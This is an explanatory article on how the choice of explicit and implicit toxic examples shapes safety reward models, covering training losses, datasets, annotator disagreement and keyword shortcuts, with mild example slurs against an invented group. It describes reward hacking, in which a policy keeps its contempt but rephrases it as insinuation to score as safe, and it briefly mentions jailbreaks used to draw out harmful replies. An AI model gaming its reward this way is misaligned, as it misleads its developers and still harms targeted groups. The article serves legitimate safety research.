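# Choosing toxic training data for safety reward models: explicit and implicit toxicity

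## What a safety reward model is and what forms toxic text takes

A safety reward model takes a user's prompt and a language model's reply and returns a number, which is higher for replies its developers would consider safe. Developers use this number to train the language model so that its replies tend to score higher. The reward model has to learn what "harmful" means from examples, many of which are toxic text, meaning text that insults, demeans or threatens people.

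A writer can express hostility toward a group by calling its members names, hinting at their failings, praising them sarcastically, or reporting facts chosen to make them look bad. Whoever assembles the training data for a safety reward model has to decide which of these forms of toxic text to include. The decision may affect what a language model trained with that reward model writes, and how easily it can earn a high score while staying just as hostile. No published experiment appears to vary only the form of the toxic examples and measure both effects, so the case for any choice has to rest on related experiments and on how reward models work.

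### How developers train the scorer

Nobody can write down a formula for harmlessness, but people can judge whether a single reply is acceptable (the *pointwise* set-up) or which of two replies is better (the *pairwise* set-up). Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

In the pointwise set-up each response carries its own label, safe or unsafe. The Chinese company DeepSeek built the safety reward model for its reasoning model this way. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the size of the dataset as 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, with labels that followed a fixed set of safety guidelines. The usual loss for a yes-or-no label (the quantity that training tries to make small) is binary cross-entropy. Let $z$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe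 one, let $r$ be the raw score, and let $p = \sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$, which squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\big[z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\big].$$

If the scorer gives a response a 90% chance of being safe, the loss is about 0.11 when the label is "safe" and about 2.3 when the label is "unsafe". In the second case, training pushes the score down strongly.

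In the pairwise set-up annotators compare two responses to the same prompt $x$ and mark one as chosen, $y_c$, and the other as rejected, $y_r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that a judge prefers the first response: $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which gives the loss

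$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training on pairs that the scorer already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore changes it very little.

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a pairwise scorer has no natural zero that divides safe from unsafe. Lambert also stresses that the "chosen" answer is often just the better of the alternatives, and that both may be wrong. If an annotator compares an open insult with a sly remark and chooses the remark as the less toxic of the two, the loss raises the remark's score relative to the insult's. In pointwise training, the same remark does harm only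 if someone labels it safe.

Pairwise data also tend to lose the strength of each preference. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers usually keep only which response was preferred before training. For Llama 2, Meta used the strength ratings by subtracting a margin $m$ inside the sigmoid, so that a strongly preferred response had to outscore the other by more. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

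DeepSeek used both kinds of scorer in one system, pairing a pointwise safety model with a pairwise helpfulness model trained on 66,000 comparisons. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning before the answer. A hostile remark in the reasoning could therefore, in principle, lower the reward.

### How the score changes the language model

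The language model in training goes by the name of the *policy*. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They subtract a *KL penalty*, a cost that grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of the model it started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

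Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

Four methods recur in the experiments on toxicity.

**Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** compares each response's reward with the reward predicted by a second learned network, the value function. The difference is the *advantage*. PPO raises the probability of tokens (the word-pieces a model generates) with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. It also clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to a narrow band around 1, which limits how far one update can move the policy.

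**Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** computes advantages without a value function. It samples a group of responses to one prompt (DeepSeek used 16), then subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every response gets the same score, every advantage is zero. So if a reward model scores an implicitly toxic reply and a civil one equally, GRPO does not train the policy to prefer the civil one.

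**Best-of-N sampling** leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes N responses, the reward model ranks them, and the user gets the top one.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)**, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), has no separate reward model. It trains the policy on the preference pairs with the pairwise loss above, but uses $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ in place of the score. A response scores well if the policy is more likely to write it than the reference model is. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model imposes the KL constraint implicitly. The policy has no external score to exploit, although it can still learn to rely on surface features of the pairs. The original paper left open how over-optimisation would appear in DPO.

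All of these methods treat the training signal as accurate, which makes them vulnerable to *reward hacking*, or gaming, in which the policy raises its score without the improvement that the score is supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between the true objective $r^*$, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy $\tilde r$, which the developer can compute. Early in training the two usually rise together. Under stronger optimisation the policy moves towards kinds of text that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial correlates of quality can dominate the score. In an example published by DeepSeek, the reward kept rising as the policy trained against a helpfulness reward model, while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The company used preference-based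 rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage because it found that more steps could lead to hacking.

Definitions of reward hacking differ in how much damage they require. A formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues adopt as background, requires the expected true reward to fall. Under a looser definition, a policy has also gamed the score if its safety score rises while its hostility stays the same. The looser definition suits toxicity better, since the obvious worry is a model that changes how it expresses contempt without expressing less of it.

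### Four ways to express one opinion

The standard distinction between explicit and implicit abuse comes from Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*. They were trying to bring order to a field in which one research group labelled a message as hate speech and another labelled much the same thing as merely offensive. They define explicit abuse as language that is "unambiguous in its potential to be abusive", such as language containing slurs. Implicit abuse "does not immediately imply or denote abuse", because ambiguous terms, sarcasm or the absence of profanity obscure it. They compare this to the distinction linguists draw between a term's literal meaning and what it suggests in a given culture. They also separate abuse directed at a particular person from abuse of a group in general, and either kind can be explicit or implicit.

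For reward training, it helps to divide implicit toxicity into implied remarks, hostile irony and loaded framing. Someone who thinks that the Dorvans, an invented immigrant community, are lazy could express that view in any of these forms.

| Form | Wording | Where the hostility lies |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit abuse | "Dorvans are lazy idiots." | In the words themselves |
| Implied remark | "If you want it finished this year, don't hire a Dorvan." | In the conclusion a reader draws |
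| Hostile irony | "What a work ethic the Dorvans have. An example to us all." | In the gap between literal praise and intended meaning |
| Loaded framing | "Inspectors at the delayed building site found Dorvan workers sitting down." | In the choice of facts |

The ironic line depends on where it appears, such as under a photograph of Dorvan builders resting in the shade. The framed line may be true, but the writer leaves out that the inspectors came at lunchtime, that the other workers were also sitting down, and that a late cement delivery caused the delay.

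A reward model that has learned to penalise only rude words will penalise the first sentence but not the other three. A policy can then raise its score by switching from the first sentence to the second, without becoming any less harmful to Dorvans.

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) divides implicit hate speech into six classes. Implicit hate speech is coded or indirect language that disparages people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race or gender. This category is narrower than toxicity in general and would exclude, for example, a sarcastic dig at a colleague's spelling.

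| Class | What it covers | A mild example |
|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Resentment of a minority's supposed privilege, with the majority as the real victim | "Dorvans get a festival. When do the rest of us get one?" |
| Incitement to violence | Flaunting the in-group's unity and power, or celebrating hate groups and their ideas | "Our people built this town, and together we'll take it back." |
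| Inferiority language | Implying that a group is worth less, up to comparisons with animals or disease | "Dorvans cope quite well with simple tasks." |
| Irony | Sarcasm, humour or satire that demeans | "What a work ethic the Dorvans have." |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Tying a group to bad traits, or spreading falsehoods that feed such ties | "Has anyone ever seen a Dorvan finish a shift?" |
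| Threatening and intimidation | Threats, including indirect ones to rights and opportunities | "Dorvans should lose their work permits." |

The classes covered 98.6% of the implicit hate in the team's sample. White grievance has its own class because the sample came from the Twitter accounts of American hate groups. A chatbot's output might well fall into different classes.

The six classes do not match the four forms. Irony is a way of speaking, while the other five mostly describe what the speaker conveys, as Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) observe of many of these categories in *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning*. The Dorvan work-ethic line is both ironic and a stereotype, and ElSherief and colleagues accept that their classes can overlap. Loaded framing has no class of its own, so the building-site sentence would probably be classed as a stereotype, like the rhetorical question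 about unfinished shifts, although the two affect a reader quite differently. So when a classifier does badly on one of these classes, the difficulty may come from the opinion, the way the writer expressed it, or both.

### Form, severity and topic

Implicit toxicity can be more severe than explicit toxicity. In the last row of the table, "Dorvans should lose their work permits" contains no rude word, but most Dorvans would presumably find it worse than being called lazy idiots. ElSherief and colleagues give much graver examples. Their inferiority class includes language that denies people's humanity or likens them to insects and disease, which scholars of mass violence treat as an early warning sign of genocide. Their threat class includes calls to take away a group's rights. Explicit toxicity also varies in severity, from a mild insult to an open threat of murder.

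Neither training set-up records severity by default. A safe-or-unsafe scheme gives the insult and the call to revoke permits the same label, and a pairwise choice alone does not show how much worse one response was. A developer who adds implicit examples to a dataset may therefore add more severe or milder content without meaning to. If the trained model then behaves better, the cause may be the change in severity rather than the form of the examples.

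Topic can mislead in the same way. If the explicit examples in a dataset are mostly about Dorvans and the implicit ones mostly about pensioners, a scorer might learn that text about Dorvans is dangerous, and a comparison of the two forms would really be a comparison of two groups. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) treats the target, type and theme of abuse as separate facets. It finds no agreed standard for such schemes, so detectors trained on different datasets give inconsistent outputs. The Dorvan sentences hold the group, the subject and the underlying opinion fixed, which is roughly what a clean test of form would need, but real datasets are seldom matched this closely.

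Text can also contain an offensive word without being abusive. Waseem and colleagues note that people use abusive terms colloquially, and that targets of abuse use them too. "I was an idiot to buy this printer" contains the insult from the first Dorvan sentence but attacks only its author, and a scorer that relies on the word will still mark it down.

### Why the boundary is disputed

The sentence "All Dorvans should leave the country" contains no slur, insult or profanity, so a test based on vocabulary classifies it as implicit, even though its meaning is plain. Schouten and colleagues deal with such cases by separating three sources of toxicity: the choice of words (*form*), what a sentence plainly asserts (*standing meaning*), and what it conveys only in its conversational setting (*utterance meaning*). Here the toxicity comes from the standing meaning. The simple split between explicit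 and implicit does not clearly classify such sentences, and ElSherief and colleagues list a very similar one, a flat demand to end non-white immigration, as implicit.

Their data suggest that ordinary readers consider some posts explicitly hateful even without swear words or known hate terms. Before labelling, the team removed posts that an automatic classifier marked as offensive, then posts containing any term from two lists of swear words and hate terms. Crowdworkers still labelled 933 of the remaining posts as explicit hate, and 4,909 as implicit. A few of the 933 may have used misspelt or novel insults that the lists missed. Even so, researchers who define explicit toxicity by keyword will collect different data from those who ask readers to label it.

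Definitions of toxicity can also be based on different things, such as the author's intention, the effect on readers, the wording, or the meaning of the message. Schouten and colleagues point out that the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google and its sister unit Jigsaw, combines several of these approaches. It defines toxicity by effect (the comment is likely to make people leave a discussion), profanity by wording, and threats by meaning. They argue for definitions based on meaning, because a reader has to work out what a message means before guessing at its motive or effects, and each further guess adds room for disagreement. The argument is persuasive but weaker for irony, because working out what an ironic message means usually involves guessing what the author intended.

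Irony and framing are the hardest cases because part of the evidence lies outside the text. "What a work ethic the Dorvans have" is a compliment when an admiring employer says it, but a sneer when it appears under the photograph. A reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so no amount of training will let it tell the two apart unless the prompt supplies the setting. Similarly, the building-site sentence reads as dull local news to anyone who doesn't know about the lunch hour and the cement, which make it a slur on Dorvans. Some writers exploit this missing context. ElSherief and colleagues describe extremist groups using coded language to keep their deniability.

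Readers often disagree about the same text. Three crowdworkers labelled each post in *Latent Hatred* as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. At least two agreed on 95.3% of posts, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. For the six finer classes, *Latent Hatred* used three research assistants trained over several sessions. Their agreement was 0.61, and 0.55 at a later check, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better instructions might raise agreement somewhat, but part of the disagreement is about what the posts mean, which instructions cannot settle. Training on majority labels hides this disagreement because a post that split its readers two to one gets the same label and the same weight in the loss as a post on which all three agreed.

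## Selecting and labelling the toxic examples

A developer can get toxic examples for a safety reward model from two kinds of collection. Content moderation researchers have gathered posts that people wrote about one another, mostly online, and safety researchers have gathered language models' responses to users' requests. The model responses look like the better match because a reward model has to score responses, but much of the harm in them is compliance with the user's request, such as explaining how to commit a crime or writing an insult.

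Eight collections cover most of the range. Jigsaw's toxic comments come from a 2018 competition to detect abuse on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Social Bias Frames (SBIC) compiles posts from several sites and adds notes on what they imply about a group. *Latent Hatred*, the source of the six classes of implicit hate, consists of tweets. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), the newest collection, contains Reddit comments together with the threads around them. DynaHate contains hateful posts that people were asked to write to try to fool a classifier. ToxiGen contains statements generated by GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, and PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, contain model responses and annotators' preferences between them.

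| Collection | Where the text comes from | Labels | Approximate size | Dominant form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw toxic comments | Wikipedia discussion pages | Six yes-or-no labels, such as insult, threat and identity hate | 160,000 training comments | Explicit |
| SBIC | Reddit, Twitter and hate forums | Offensiveness, target group, implied statement | 45,000 posts | Mixed, with many jokes |
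| *Latent Hatred* | Twitter accounts of US hate groups, minus openly offensive tweets | Explicit, implicit or neither; six classes; target; implied statement | 19,000 tweets | Implicit |
| *ToxiREX* | Reddit threads about 15 news events, in six languages | Implied claim, its target, the author's attitude to it | 125,000 comments labelled by GPT-4o, 3,000 by people | Claims about groups and individuals, implied or plainly stated |
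| DynaHate | People trying to fool a classifier | Hateful or not, type, target | 41,000 posts | Mixed |
| ToxiGen | GPT-3, prompted with statements about 13 minority groups | Toxic or benign, mostly taken from the type of prompt | 274,000 statements | Implicit |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | Crowdworkers trying to draw harmful replies from a chatbot | Preference between two replies | 42,000 comparisons | Harmful compliance |
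| PKU-SafeRLHF | Model answers to mostly harmful questions | Safe or unsafe, 19 kinds of harm, three levels of severity, preferences | 265,000 answers | Harmful compliance |

The two preference datasets are old by the standards of the field, but developers still use them. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model trained partly on PKU-SafeRLHF to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) presents a safety dataset for models that take images as well as text, and uses HH-RLHF dialogues as demonstrations for generating new queries. The mix of explicit and implicit toxicity that Anthropic's crowdworkers produced for HH-RLHF in 2022 can therefore carry over into data made four years later.

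Social media posts need some conversion before they are very useful for reward training. A tweet has no prompt, and few chatbots write the way a hate group posts. The Reddit comments are closest to the right format, because each belongs to a chain of about five and replies to the one before it. A developer could treat the earlier comments as the prompt and the last one as the response, although the tone would still be that of strangers arguing about the news.

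### How collection fixes the form

The share of hate that is implicit varies widely between datasets. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) labelled 10,000 Persian tweets for *ParsHate* and found that 31% were hateful, but only 7% of those were implicit. In ElSherief and colleagues' *Latent Hatred*, 84% of the hateful tweets were implicit in the first round of labelling. Most of this gap probably comes from how the two teams chose their tweets. Bokaei and colleagues took half of theirs at random and spread the other half evenly across the range of a hate classifier's scores. ElSherief and colleagues started with 4.7 million tweets from prominent hate-group accounts, kept those containing words typical of each group's ideology, and then removed the openly offensive ones.

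Most older datasets lean toward explicit toxicity, because their makers searched for offensive words. ElSherief and colleagues found profanity in 70% of the hateful posts in a dataset built from a lexicon of hate terms and 74% of those in one built from offensive terms. The share was 28% in a random sample from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and 3% in their own data. Profanity is a rough proxy for explicit toxicity, since people can swear and insinuate in the same post, and the posts also came from different sites. Still, the first two datasets give developers relatively few hateful posts without profanity to train on.

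Once the openly abusive posts are filtered out, the remaining classes are very uneven in size. Of the 4,153 implicit tweets that experts classified for *Latent Hatred*, 1,455 expressed white grievance, 134 were ironic and 57 were threatening. To find more of the rare kinds, the team trained a classifier on the existing labels and ran it over 364,300 unlabelled tweets. For each of the three rarest classes, annotators then labelled a random sample of 1,800 tweets that the classifier had assigned to that class. The team also added posts from SBIC and the Gab sample. The number of ironic posts rose to 797. ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may find mainly the easy cases and that posts from other datasets have their own surface patterns. In SBIC, for instance, 31% of the posts are questions that lead up to a mean joke.

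Adversarial writing produces whatever kinds of text the current classifier misses. DynaHate's writers could see whether the classifier had caught a post, and the organisers retrained it between rounds. Once a classifier can detect slurs, this process pushes writers towards implicit toxicity, but it also rewards odd spellings and convoluted sentences. Open derogation is still common in the collection, so a developer who wants implicit text in particular has to ask writers for it.

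ToxiGen gave GPT-3 a list of statements about a minority group and had it continue the list. For part of the data, it also steered GPT-3 towards text that a toxicity classifier would misjudge. Very few of the results contain a slur or a swear word. The method lets a developer produce many examples and choose which groups appear in them. Its weakness is that most labels record whether the examples in the prompt were toxic, not whether any reader found the new statement toxic.

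Developers often get toxic responses from modern chatbots by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A jailbroken model does what the user asks, so its responses contain contempt mainly where the user requested it. The rules for labelling these responses also tend to define harm as complying with a harmful request. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) prints the instructions for an automatic safety judge, which define a safe response as one that declines the harmful request. The judge must consider whether the response provides harmful content, "not just the tone". This is sensible for instructions on making a poison, which are equally dangerous whether they are polite or rude. But the same rules would probably count the reply "I can't help with that, though I see why a Dorvan would ask" as safe because it declines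 the request, even though it implies contempt for Dorvans.

### The thin supply of loaded framing

None of the eight collections has a label for loaded framing. The closest material comes from research on propaganda. In a 2020 task at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, systems had to find propaganda techniques in news articles. Annotators had marked passages with 14 categories of technique, including loaded language, name-calling and causal oversimplification. A 2023 task covered more languages and added labels for an article's frame, such as economics or security.

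These labels fit the purpose only in part. "Loaded language" means emotionally charged wording ("the Dorvan menace"), which is often close to explicit abuse. A frame label records the angle of an article, not whether it is hostile to anyone, and a writer can use any of the techniques against a policy such as a tax rather than a group of people. A bigger gap is that the labels don't cover the selection of facts. "Inspectors at the delayed building site found Dorvan workers sitting down" contains no charged word and may exaggerate nothing. An annotator could mark it as loaded only after learning that the workers were on their lunch hour and the cement was late. A developer who wants examples like this will probably have to create them by taking a complete set of facts and writing two accounts, one that includes the innocent explanation and one that omits it.

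NVIDIA had a related problem while preparing its open language model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It found in audits that some of the models it used to write training examples occasionally produced text that promoted nationalistic narratives or implicitly sided with a political entity. NVIDIA removed the examples that matched keyword patterns such as "our nation" and "our values". Such a filter catches text written from the viewpoint of a member of the nation, but misses text that is slanted only because it leaves out inconvenient facts. The examples were for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses, but reward data would pose the same difficulty.

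### What two developers report

DeepSeek does not break down its 106,000 safety examples by kind of harm or by form of toxicity. The company wanted the reward model to catch bias as well as other harmful content, so the data may include some contempt, but how much of that contempt is implicit is unknown.

For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA takes prompts from four public datasets, two covering unsafe content and two covering common jailbreaks, and adds safe prompts for balance. Five open models write candidate responses. After filtering, NVIDIA randomly picks one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt.

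| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe response, which the model writes under instructions that encourage a suitable refusal | A harmful response, obtained with a jailbreak or by asking directly and letting a moderation classifier pick out the harmful ones |
| Safe | An ordinary answer that the moderation classifier passes | A needless refusal, obtained with a refusal template |

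The second row guards against a common failure, in which a model learns that refusing is always safe. But under this rule, the rejected response to a safe prompt is always a refusal. Suppose a user asks how to choose a builder, and a model gives sound advice but adds, "If you want it finished this year, don't hire a Dorvan." The recipe never uses this response as a rejected example. If the classifier misses the remark, the response can be used as the chosen example, and the reward model learns to score it above a polite refusal.

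How often this happens depends on how often the five models make such remarks unprompted, which NVIDIA does not report. NVIDIA also does not break down the rejected responses by form. The general preference data that NVIDIA mixed with the safety pairs might correct some of the damage, because people may have marked down sneering answers in it. The reward model also writes out its reasoning about both responses before it scores them, which might help it detect an implication, although the training data would still determine which response it learns to prefer.

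For the larger *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA added fine-tuning prompts meant to elicit demographic bias. It used small classifiers, including one for demographic targeting, to decide what kind of response each prompt should get. These prompts should elicit more contempt, but the final step is still a moderation classifier that removes the responses it flags as unsafe, so the result again depends on what that classifier can detect.

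### What a moderation classifier leaves out

NVIDIA warned in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) that its safety model could both raise false alarms and miss unsafe text, and left measuring the error rate against human labels to future work. Results on the Persian tweets suggest that such errors can differ greatly between explicit and implicit hate. Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, to detect hate. Both scored about 84 out of 100 on explicit hate using F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but they found only 3.7% and 5.0% of the implicit cases.

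Those two percentages should be read with caution. Judging by the dataset's proportions, the test set had only about forty implicit tweets, and the training set had fewer than two hundred. About a sixth of Llama 3's errors on implicit tweets concerned the target of the hate, so a filter that only has to decide whether a text is hateful might do better. An English-language moderation classifier with more varied training data might do better still. But even a much smaller weakness of this kind would distort reward data.

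Suppose a model writes 100 explicitly hateful responses and 100 implicitly hateful ones, and the classifier flags 80 of the explicit responses and 10 of the implicit ones. The rejected pool then contains eight explicit examples for every implicit one. The other 20 explicit and 90 implicit responses go into the safe pool, and some of them may become chosen responses. Generating more text doesn't help, because the mix in each pool stays the same.

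A stronger general-purpose model can replace the classifier, though the gain is uncertain. Bokaei and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-5 without training it on the tweets. Implicit hate made up 22% of the hate it missed, against 31% for the fine-tuned Llama 3. This comparison slightly overstates GPT-5's advantage, because GPT-5 did worse overall, and a smaller share of more misses can be just as many tweets. It also tended to flag harmless metaphors as hateful. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and its successors may well recognise implied meaning better, but a developer would have to check that on labelled examples of each form.

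Even a dataset built to study implicit toxicity can depend on a model to filter its comments. Toxic comments were rare among the 4.5 million that Schouten and colleagues started with, so they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, pick out the toxic threads, and kept the roughly 10% it selected. They expected to lose little implicit toxicity, since language models tend to call too much text toxic. Their later results cast some doubt on this. Of 47 English comments in which all three human annotators had found a toxic implication, GPT-4o reported no implication in 14. Keeping whole threads gives some protection, because a toxic comment that the model misses is still kept if the model flags another comment in the thread. This doesn't protect the training labels, which GPT-4o also wrote, so a scorer trained on them would learn its errors.

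### Why annotators disagree about implicit cases

Human labels avoid the classifier's blind spots, but annotators disagree with one another. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Three native speakers labelled every tweet in *ParsHate*. Their kappa was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit. A majority vote was not enough to settle the label for about 16% of the implicit tweets, compared with 6% of the explicit ones. The annotators also marked the words that expressed the hostility, and again agreed less on implicit tweets (0.44) than on explicit ones (0.64).

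Allusions to culture or history caused annotators the most trouble. They appeared in nearly half of the implicit tweets, and agreement on them was only 0.43, mainly because some annotators recognised an allusion that others missed. In one tweet, the writer asks a group of clerics what colour of rope they prefer. None of the words are hateful, and a reader who doesn't know that offering a rope refers to hanging sees only an odd question. Agreement on sarcasm and figurative language was higher, at 0.55, and the disagreements there were about whether a tweet was hateful or merely critical. Background notes would help annotators recognise allusions but would not resolve those disagreements.

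Some of the difficulty applies to all hate speech. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that even expert annotators disagreed more on posts that the majority had labelled hateful (an average disagreement score of 0.50) than on the others (0.13). Posts that named a social group had more disagreement overall, but among the hateful posts, those that named a group had less. This would fit the trouble with implicit cases, since a writer who hints often leaves the target unnamed. In *ParsHate*, 35% of the hateful tweets did not name the group they attacked.

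Annotators sometimes agree more often on implicit hate than on explicit hate. This happened in *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021), where annotators with at least four weeks of training labelled tweets, some of which included images, although overall agreement was modest (a kappa of 0.40). The researchers suggest two possible reasons. They had expected implicit hate to be difficult, so they explained it more fully in the instructions. Annotators also often could not tell whether a slur was hostile or came from a member of the group who had reclaimed it. If the first reason is right, developers can improve agreement somewhat by writing better instructions.

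High agreement can also come from an easy sample. Two annotators in *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech* (2017) reached a kappa of 0.855 after several rounds of discussion, but a classifier had already tagged all 1,000 of their tweets as hateful. The discussion surely helped, but the classifier may have missed the tweets that were hardest to label.

Agreement was lowest for the Reddit comments. Averaged over the six languages, agreement on whether a comment might be toxic was 0.42. Where all the annotators saw some toxic implication, agreement was 0.19 on whether it was sarcastic and 0.03, barely above chance, on whether it involved a stereotype. This is partly because a comment can imply several things, and each annotator described the one that seemed most important. In one English comment, the writer supposes that Turks might see an earthquake as divine punishment for their president's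 turn away from secularism. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks, and the other two recorded bad behaviour by the president or the government. The annotators later agreed that all three readings were correct.

When Schouten and colleagues reviewed the 47 English comments, they found many cases like this. At first, all annotators gave the same answer on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After correcting slips and counting compatible answers as agreement, the researchers found agreement on at least 72% of the comments for every question. Most of the remaining differences came from readings that the other annotators accepted as reasonable.

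### What context, notes and graded labels add

The annotators of the Reddit comments could see the original post and the surrounding thread, which is often the only way to recognise irony. This context helps a reward model only if the model receives it too. Otherwise, "What a work ethic the Dorvans have" may appear in the training data with the label "safe" in one example and "unsafe" in another, with nothing to explain the difference. Developers therefore have to include the context in the prompt or leave such examples out.

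Labels are easier to check when annotators also write down what the text implies. For each implicitly hateful tweet in *Latent Hatred*, two annotators wrote down the target group and a short statement of what the tweet implied about it. Schouten and colleagues separately record who the implication is about, whether it concerns their situation, qualities or behaviour, and whether the author seems to believe it or want it. In one thread, a user asks why Ukrainians think they may join a protest in a country that isn't theirs. The annotators marked this as implying that Ukrainian refugees in Poland behave badly, and marked the user as believing it.

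With such notes, a developer can see whether two annotators disagreed about the meaning of a comment or only about whether that meaning is toxic. The developer can also find posts that express one opinion in different forms, like the sentences about Dorvans, and check that the explicit and implicit halves of a dataset contain attacks on the same groups. The notes are slow to write, which partly explains why people annotated fewer than 3,000 of the Reddit comments.

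Graded labels record severity, which a safe-or-unsafe label discards. PKU-SafeRLHF has three severity levels. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) proposes a scale that separates comments that disparage a group from those that also suggest taking action against it. On such a scale, "Dorvans should lose their work permits" would rank as more severe than "Dorvans are lazy idiots". The paper expects annotators to agree more often with this scale than with a yes-or-no question, but does not aim for perfect agreement.

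A cheaper option is to keep the annotators' votes, since $z$ in the pointwise loss can take any value from 0 to 1. If one annotator in three calls a response safe, the developer can set $z$ to 1/3, and the loss is then lowest when the model gives the response a one-in-three chance of being safe. This preserves the doubt that a majority label hides. However, the votes don't measure severity. *Annotating for Hate Speech* warns that annotators are less likely to notice unintentional discrimination, and the rope tweet shows that a reader can overlook a call for someone's death. A grave remark that one annotator in three fails to understand would get a higher safety score than a mild insult that everyone recognises.

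## What the reward model learns from each form

A reward model usually starts out as a trained language model, so it can already represent the words in a reply and at least part of what the reply means. Training adjusts the model to make its scores match the safety labels, whether those scores depend on the words or the meaning. If nearly all the toxic examples contain slurs or insults, the model can match most labels by recognising those words. Researchers call a surface feature that stands in for meaning a *shortcut*.

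### How an insult becomes a shortcut

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 toxic responses, 950 of which contain an insult, and 1,000 safe responses, 10 of which do. A scorer that looks only for insults minimizes its average pointwise loss by giving each response that contains one a 1% chance of being safe, and every other response a 95% chance. Its loss is 0.13, about four-fifths lower than the 0.69 of a scorer that gives every response a 50% chance.

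The rest of the loss gives much weaker guidance. Each example pushes the raw score by an amount equal to the gap between the predicted probability $p$ and the label $z$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{point}}}{\partial r} = p - z.$$

For a toxic response with an insult, the gap is only about 0.01, because the scorer already scores it correctly. Each of the 50 toxic responses without an insult has a gap of 0.95, which pushes the score strongly downwards. But 990 safe responses also lack an insult, and each pushes the score upwards by 0.05, so the two totals cancel. The scorer can improve further only by finding something that separates the 50 from the 990. That could be their meaning, or the fact that most of the 50 mention Dorvans. A large enough scorer could also memorise the 50.

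Pairwise training has the same weakness. If every rejected response contains an insult and no chosen response does, a reward model that just deducts five points for an insult has a loss of 0.007 on every pair, so it learns almost nothing more from the data.

Implicit examples remove this cue, since no single word in "If you want it finished this year, don't hire a Dorvan" is toxic. But the model can learn other cues instead. If a developer's implicit examples are all about immigrants and the safe responses are about recipes and spreadsheets, the name of an immigrant group predicts the label as well as the insults did. The scorer might then give a low score to "The Dorvan festival starts on Friday" and miss a sly remark about pensioners.

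### Keywords and labels in older datasets

Most of the direct evidence on these shortcuts comes from classifiers that label posts as toxic or harmless, not from reward models. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) traced classifiers' mistakes to how researchers had built three tweet collections, Davidson, Founta and AbuseEval. They searched each collection for 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words, and their counts give the following shares of posts with at least one of these keywords.

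| Dataset | All posts | Harmless posts | Offensive or abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 99% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| Founta | 32% | 8% | 82% |
| AbuseEval | 15% | 6% | 32% |

Keywords are very common in Davidson, but they are a weak predictor of the label because the harmless posts contain them too. Only a third of the posts in Founta contain keywords, but their presence predicts the label very well.

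Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest. On all three, it tended to miss harmful posts that contained no keywords. It also flagged harmless posts that contained keywords, most often in Founta and least often in Davidson. So these false alarms depended less on the number of slurs in the data than on how closely the slurs correlated with the labels.

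The annotators' instructions help explain the difference. Davidson's annotators had detailed definitions and a warning not to judge words in isolation. Founta's annotators started with very brief definitions, which the researchers developed during the work. These annotators labelled at least one friendly use of a reclaimed slur as hateful. If annotators label a word as hateful however it is used, a model trained on their labels can learn to do the same.

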